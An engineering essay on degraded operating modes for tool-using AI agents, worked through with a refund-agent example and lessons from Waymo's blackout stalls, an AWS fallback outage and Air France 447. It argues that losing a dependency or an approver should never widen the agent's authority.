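The simplest design has one boundary and the agent stops outside it, so an assessor has only one set of permissions to test. Tuan and Sanyal's envelope works like this, since no part of it records the health of a tool. Hsu and colleagues similarly want an agent to halt, refuse or escalate when it finds itself outside its assessed domain. Stopping still takes preparation, and for agents that act without anyone's approval at the time, Hsu and colleagues require a safe state that the firm has defined and tested.

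The developer can attach conditions to each action so that a single boundary doesn't stop all work. For example, the agent could need a working order lookup to pay a refund but not to answer a question about the returns policy.

In the second design, the harness switches between a few named modes, such as "no order data". Each mode has its own permissions, customer message and test for returning to normal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on robots, argues that developers should give a degraded mode an explicit boundary rather than treat it as normal operation with worse performance.

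The third design recalculates the limits whenever the health of a dependency changes, as Colwell's software does for a vehicle. The refund agent has no braking formula to calculate with, but the shop could build a rough substitute from its own records:

L = B / q

Here L is the refund limit, B is the average loss the shop accepts on a refund of that size, and q is the share of refunds that are wrong. If the shop accepts an average loss of $1 and 1% of refunds are wrong, the limit is $100. If 4% are wrong when the agent uses day-old order data, the limit falls to $25. The formula assumes that the shop loses the full amount of a wrong refund. It also requires enough past refunds to estimate q, and it fails if customers learn to send false claims during outages.

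All three designs fit one notation, which is an adaptation of the vehicle engineers' restricted domain for this discussion and not an established standard. Let h list the health of the refund agent's dependencies:

h = (order lookup, payment tool, policy text, approver)

Each entry is working, impaired, down or unknown. E(h) is the set of actions the agent may take in that state, with their limits.

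- With one boundary around everything, E(h) is the full envelope E₀ when every entry is "working" and empty otherwise.
- With named modes, E(h) is always one of a few sets that the developer wrote in advance.
- With recalculated limits, a rule works out E(h) each time h changes. It can use a measurement, such as the age of the order data, in place of the word "impaired".

"Unknown" is a separate entry mainly because of payments. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes timeouts as well as a service that carries out only part of a request and may not report an error. For example, a payment tool might send a refund without marking the order as refunded. Waiting is enough if the tool is down, but it doesn't resolve whether a payment went through.

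The harness should set h, because models are poor at judging how long a fault will last. Iannillo and colleagues found that their agents treated failures as transient and retried with small changes to the request. One agent whose tool was permanently broken attributed the failure to the format of its query. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for agents to report their condition, already names conditions such as "rate-limited", "auth-error" and "dependency-down". A developer would still have to decide what the agent may do in each state.

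### Should losing a dependency ever add authority?

A natural rule for the second and third designs is that losing a dependency never widens what the agent may do. Rank the health of each dependency from best to worst as working, impaired, down and unknown. If h′ is the same as h except that some dependencies are in worse health, then

E(h′) ⊆ E(h)

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a similar rule that an agent can't delegate more permission than it has. They also warn that software must not bypass a control service just because it is unreachable.

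In response to the San Francisco blackout, Waymo gave its cars authority to cross dark traffic signals without remote confirmation, which seems to break the rule.

What changed, however, was the evidence available to the car. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director explained that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regionwide outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact the remote team. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported the exchange. A dark signal with no explanation could mean many things, but the notice tells the car which one it is facing. Adding the evidence e to the rule gives

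E(h′, e) ⊆ E(h, e)

so that worse health can't widen authority while the evidence stays the same. To check a permission against this version, the developer can ask whether it would also apply if the approver were free to answer. As Waymo describes its remedy, a car with an outage notice may cross whether or not the remote team is busy, so the remedy passes. A car that crossed because nobody had replied would fail. For the shop, a recall notice for a faulty kettle could justify refunds without a manager's approval, but the manager's absence couldn't.

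*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes a design that slightly breaks the rule. Its agents manage data centres, where a simulation called a digital twin normally validates each action. If the twin is down, the agents may act without validation as long as they don't increase power use, move workloads or change network routing. They hold all other actions until the twin returns. The outage therefore removes a validation requirement for some actions. The developer could restore the rule by exempting these low-risk actions from validation at all times.

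The blackout is also a reason not to make the rule absolute, because stopping can do harm. According to Wang, officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes by Waymo cars. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Developers of such systems may need a few exceptions, which they should write before an emergency, though less urgent tasks such as refunds can usually wait.

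### Modes for the refund agent

Hsu and colleagues grade actions by how easily someone can undo them. Reading records changes nothing, and a firm can correct its internal notes. A message to a customer is hard to take back, and they class moving funds as irreversible. The modes below are based on this grading, and the first action they disable is making payments. The time limits and test counts are illustrative.

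| Mode | Entry signal | Permitted actions | Message to the customer | Exit test | Safe stopping state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All four dependencies pass their checks | Answer questions, look up orders, record claims, check earlier payments, pay up to $100, pay more with approval | None | Not applicable | No payment in progress, notes saved |
| No order data | Five lookups time out in a row, or the data is over an hour old | Answer policy questions, record claims, check earlier payments | "I can't see your order right now, but I've recorded your claim." | Three correct lookups of a test order, ten minutes apart | Claim saved, no payment started |
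| Payments uncertain | A payment call fails or times out | Everything in Normal except new payments | "I can't confirm your refund yet. We're checking it." | Every open payment settled, then a successful $1 test refund | Open payments listed for an employee, with their idempotency keys |
| No policy text | The text is missing or has the wrong version number | Look up orders, record claims, check earlier payments | "I can't confirm yet whether you qualify for a refund." | The harness loads the current version | Claim saved without a decision |
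| No approver | A request goes unanswered for 15 minutes | Everything in Normal except refunds above $100 | "A manager has to approve this refund, and none is available yet." | A manager signs in | Request saved, with a fresh check before any payment |
| Stop | The harness can't establish the state of its dependencies, or can't save claims | Hand over to an employee | "I can't help with this right now. Please contact our staff." | An employee restarts the agent | No new calls, and a list of any unfinished ones |

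If two faults occur at once, the agent may do only what both modes allow. For example, if order data is unavailable and payments are uncertain, it can answer policy questions, record claims and check earlier payments.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle writes at 2 p.m., while the lookup is down. The harness is already in "no order data" mode, so its code blocks refund calls. The agent records her claim and tells her about the outage. At 2:40 p.m. the lookup passes its third test, and the harness returns to normal mode. The agent looks up her order and checks the date of her claim against the 30-day limit, because otherwise an outage on day 30 would make her lose the refund.

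The agent also needs a safe way to enter each degraded mode. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot arm carrying a heavy load may have to secure the load before it stops. Similarly, if the payment tool fails halfway through a refund, the harness should record the open payment before it does anything else.

Recording claims requires a working case log, which is a fifth dependency. The developer should keep the log separate from the order system, or one outage could disable both the lookup and the degraded mode meant for when the lookup fails.

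The harness can also write the customer's message. *The Agent Degraded-Mode Spec Is the Document You Didn't Write*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends attaching a structured notice to each reply that lists the missing tools, the age of the data and what the user should do. The notice appears even if the model doesn't mention the fault, and the shop can count how often customers received one. The post also recommends a separate rule for each kind of failure of each tool, because old data can be harmless for one question and unacceptable for another. It cites no source for its claims that customers prefer this honesty.

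### How much work modes could save

If each of the four dependencies works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all four work at once about 96.1% of the time (0.99⁴). An agent that stops for every fault is then out of service for about 14 days a year.

What the shop can recover from those days depends on what customers ask for. Suppose half the requests are policy questions, which need only the policy text. Another 40% are small refunds, which need everything except the approver, and 10% are large refunds, which need all four. Out of 10,000 requests, the agent completes:

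| Requests | Agent stops for every fault | Agent stops only the affected actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 policy questions | 4,803 | 4,950 |
| 4,000 small refunds | 3,842 | 3,881 |
| 1,000 large refunds | 961 | 961 |
| Total | 9,606 | 9,792 |

Stopping only the affected actions recovers 186 of the 394 lost requests, or nearly half, and most of those are policy questions. The developer could recover the same 186 without named modes, by using a single boundary with conditions attached to each action. Named modes add help with the other 208 requests, by recording claims and giving customers an accurate message, and they also provide a controlled return to normal.

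The sum changes when dependencies share a cause of downtime. Suppose half of each dependency's downtime comes from a single cause, such as a cloud outage, that takes down all four.

| How faults occur | Completed if the agent stops for every fault | Completed if it stops only the affected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9,606 | 9,792 |
| Half the downtime shared | 9,752 | 9,845 |
| All the downtime shared | 9,900 | 9,900 |

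All the dependencies are up at the same time more often when their faults coincide, because the same total downtime falls on fewer days. But the agent can do less on the days when faults occur. The gain halves in the second row and disappears in the third.

The assumption of 99% availability is least realistic for the approver. A manager who works 40 hours a week is available 24% of the time. If requests arrive evenly day and night, an agent that stops whenever any dependency is missing completes 23% of them, while one that stops only the affected actions completes 91%. For a shop with one manager, the manager's absence matters far more than tool outages.

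### Objections to degraded modes

Four states for each dependency turn the refund agent's sixteen combinations into 256, which is too many to write a mode for each. The developer can instead write a separate restriction for each dependency and apply them all together:

E(h) = E₀ ∩ R₁(h₁) ∩ R₂(h₂) ∩ R₃(h₃) ∩ R₄(h₄)

Rᵢ(hᵢ) is the set of actions that remain acceptable given the health of dependency i. The refund agent needs at most 12 of these restrictions, three for each dependency. If each restriction tightens as health worsens, losing a dependency never gives the agent more authority. If faults are independent, exactly one dependency is down for 98.5% of the time that any are down, so the developer can test single faults first.

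Separate restrictions can clash even when each is reasonable. Suppose a manager's approval for a large refund expires after five minutes, but a slow lookup takes ten minutes to recheck the order. Together, these limits prevent every large refund.

Amazon's engineers complain instead that backup arrangements rarely run, so nobody knows whether they work. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage in about 2001. Amazon's web servers displayed shipping speeds from a cache, a nearby copy of the data, and queried the main database if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, when it should have lost only its shipping speeds, and warehouses worldwide stopped because they relied on the same database.

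That backup did the same job by another route, which put extra load on a system that couldn't handle it. Most of the refund agent's modes do less work, so they are unlikely to overload anything during the outage, although the saved claims could cause a surge of work afterwards. Amazon's warning applies more directly to a mode in which every agent switches to the courier's records when the order system fails.

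If a backup is essential, AWS advises using it constantly in normal operation. The shop could get some delivery dates from the courier every day, and could run a few conversations a week in each of the other modes with an employee standing by. Daily use also makes access to the courier's records one of the agent's normal permissions, so an outage doesn't add a new one.

AWS prefers to make the main system more reliable, for instance by sending data ahead of time to the machines that will need it. If the shop stored the policy text inside the harness, the agent would depend on three outside services instead of four, and all of them would be working at once 97.0% of the time instead of 96.1%. An agent that stopped for every fault would then complete 97 more requests in 10,000 without any new modes, which is about half the gain from stopping only the affected actions. A developer should probably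 look for changes like this before adding degraded modes.

Modes can also confuse the people who work with them. An Airbus A330 normally keeps its pilots from stalling it, even if they hold the control stick fully back. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the aircraft lost reliable speed readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without stall protection. One pilot called out the change, but the pilot at the controls may not have understood what it meant. If he still believed the aircraft couldn't stall, the stall warning would have made no sense to him. He may not even have noticed the warning, because an altitude alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

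The crash shows the danger of a protection that disappears along with the data it needs. It isn't evidence that one boundary is safer than several modes, because it had several causes and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A harness could lose a protection in the same way if its code skips the 30-day check when the delivery date is missing. The refund modes avoid this because the harness blocks payments even if the model or the manager is wrong about the current mode. The harness should also repeat the mode in every prompt, since compaction could otherwise remove it, and show it on each approval request.

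These modes begin only when the harness detects a fault, and silent failures are hard to detect. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) calls an agent's state degraded when the agent must recheck its usual assumptions before relying on them. The paper doesn't assume that any one mechanism can recognise every kind of degradation. A partial solution is to let the label "working" expire, so that if the harness hasn't received a correct answer about a test order for ten minutes, it changes the lookup's status to "unknown". This would catch a lookup stuck on yesterday's data if the test order changes every few minutes, but not one that returns the wrong record for a single customer.

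Degraded modes also carry a risk that a single boundary doesn't, because the agent keeps working after the first fault, and whatever caused that fault may already have damaged something else. The harness should therefore recheck the other dependencies before it enters any mode except Stop.

The last objection is that degraded operation can become normal. If the agent records claims for weeks, the shop may feel little pressure to repair the lookup while customers wait for their money. Sharma and Shah want the software to record each degraded mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. *Physical AI* suggests that near misses and rejected actions can reveal shrinking safety margins, so the shop could also track how often the harness refuses a call. But a deadline is more likely than a record to get the lookup repaired.

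### A simpler template from aviation

Airlines already use deadlines of this kind. A minimum equipment list states which items on an aircraft may be out of order when it departs, under what conditions and for how long. The manufacturer and the aviation authority draw up a master list for the aircraft type, and each airline writes its own version, which can be stricter but not more lenient. Common repair deadlines are 3, 10 and 120 days, depending on the item.

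A list for the refund agent would fit on a card.

| Item | May the agent start work without it? | Condition | Repair deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Yes | No refunds | 1 day |
| Payment tool | Yes | No payments, and an employee settles any open ones | 1 day |
| Policy text | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Approver | Yes | No refunds above $100 | 3 days |

After the deadline, the agent stops until someone repairs the item or a named person grants an extension. The harness checks the list before each conversation, so the developer doesn't have to design a switch for every point in a task.

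A minimum equipment list mainly governs departure, and pilots have other procedures for faults in the air. A similar check before an agent starts work would suit conversations of a few minutes, but it would be much less suited to an overnight job with 10,000 records, because something could easily fail after the job has started. The agent would need its own procedure for such failures, which could be as simple as finishing or recording the current payment and then stopping. Even with the list, airlines still have to consider how several broken items might interact.

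### Who proposes modes for agents

Several groups proposed degraded modes for software agents in 2026, but most did not test them against the alternatives. Sharma and Shah's architecture includes "degraded profiles", such as fixed rules when a remote model is unavailable or human review when confidence drops. Sharma and Shah leave the choice of profile to each application, so a customer-support agent might give a limited answer where a safety-critical controller would halt. Their paper is a design proposal and reports no trial.

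In *SafeHarness*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harness with five levels of degradation. When it detects a possible attack, it limits the agent to less risky classes of tool, then restores access after a quiet period. Like Mut and colleagues, they object to all-or-nothing limits, here meaning defences that can only pass or block an action. In their tests, the harness reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% on average, but that figure is for four layers of defence combined, and the tests involved attacks, not outages.

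The solar telescope's four-level system is closer to a design for outages. *JW-ASTClaw* reports that the system moves down a level within a minute of losing its remote model and logs each switch. The developers haven't yet measured how well the local backup model performs at the observatory, because its hardware hasn't been installed.

None of these works compares named modes with a single boundary on the same tasks and faults. Roy's simulation of selective restrictions came close, but it didn't use a language model. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detour Is the Danger* that after a tool failure, some models completed more tasks safely when the harness suggested a permitted alternative than when it only blocked the forbidden step.

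Researchers could run a fairly simple direct trial by giving the same agent the same refund requests and faults under four harnesses. One would stop for every fault, one would attach conditions to each action, one would use named modes, and one would recalculate the limits. Including the second is most important for a fair comparison, because it may provide much of the benefit of named modes while needing fewer rules. Some faults should be silent, some should occur at the same time, and some should begin or end halfway through a payment. For each harness, the researchers would count wrong payments, completed requests and false statements to customers, and measure how long the agent spent in the wrong mode.
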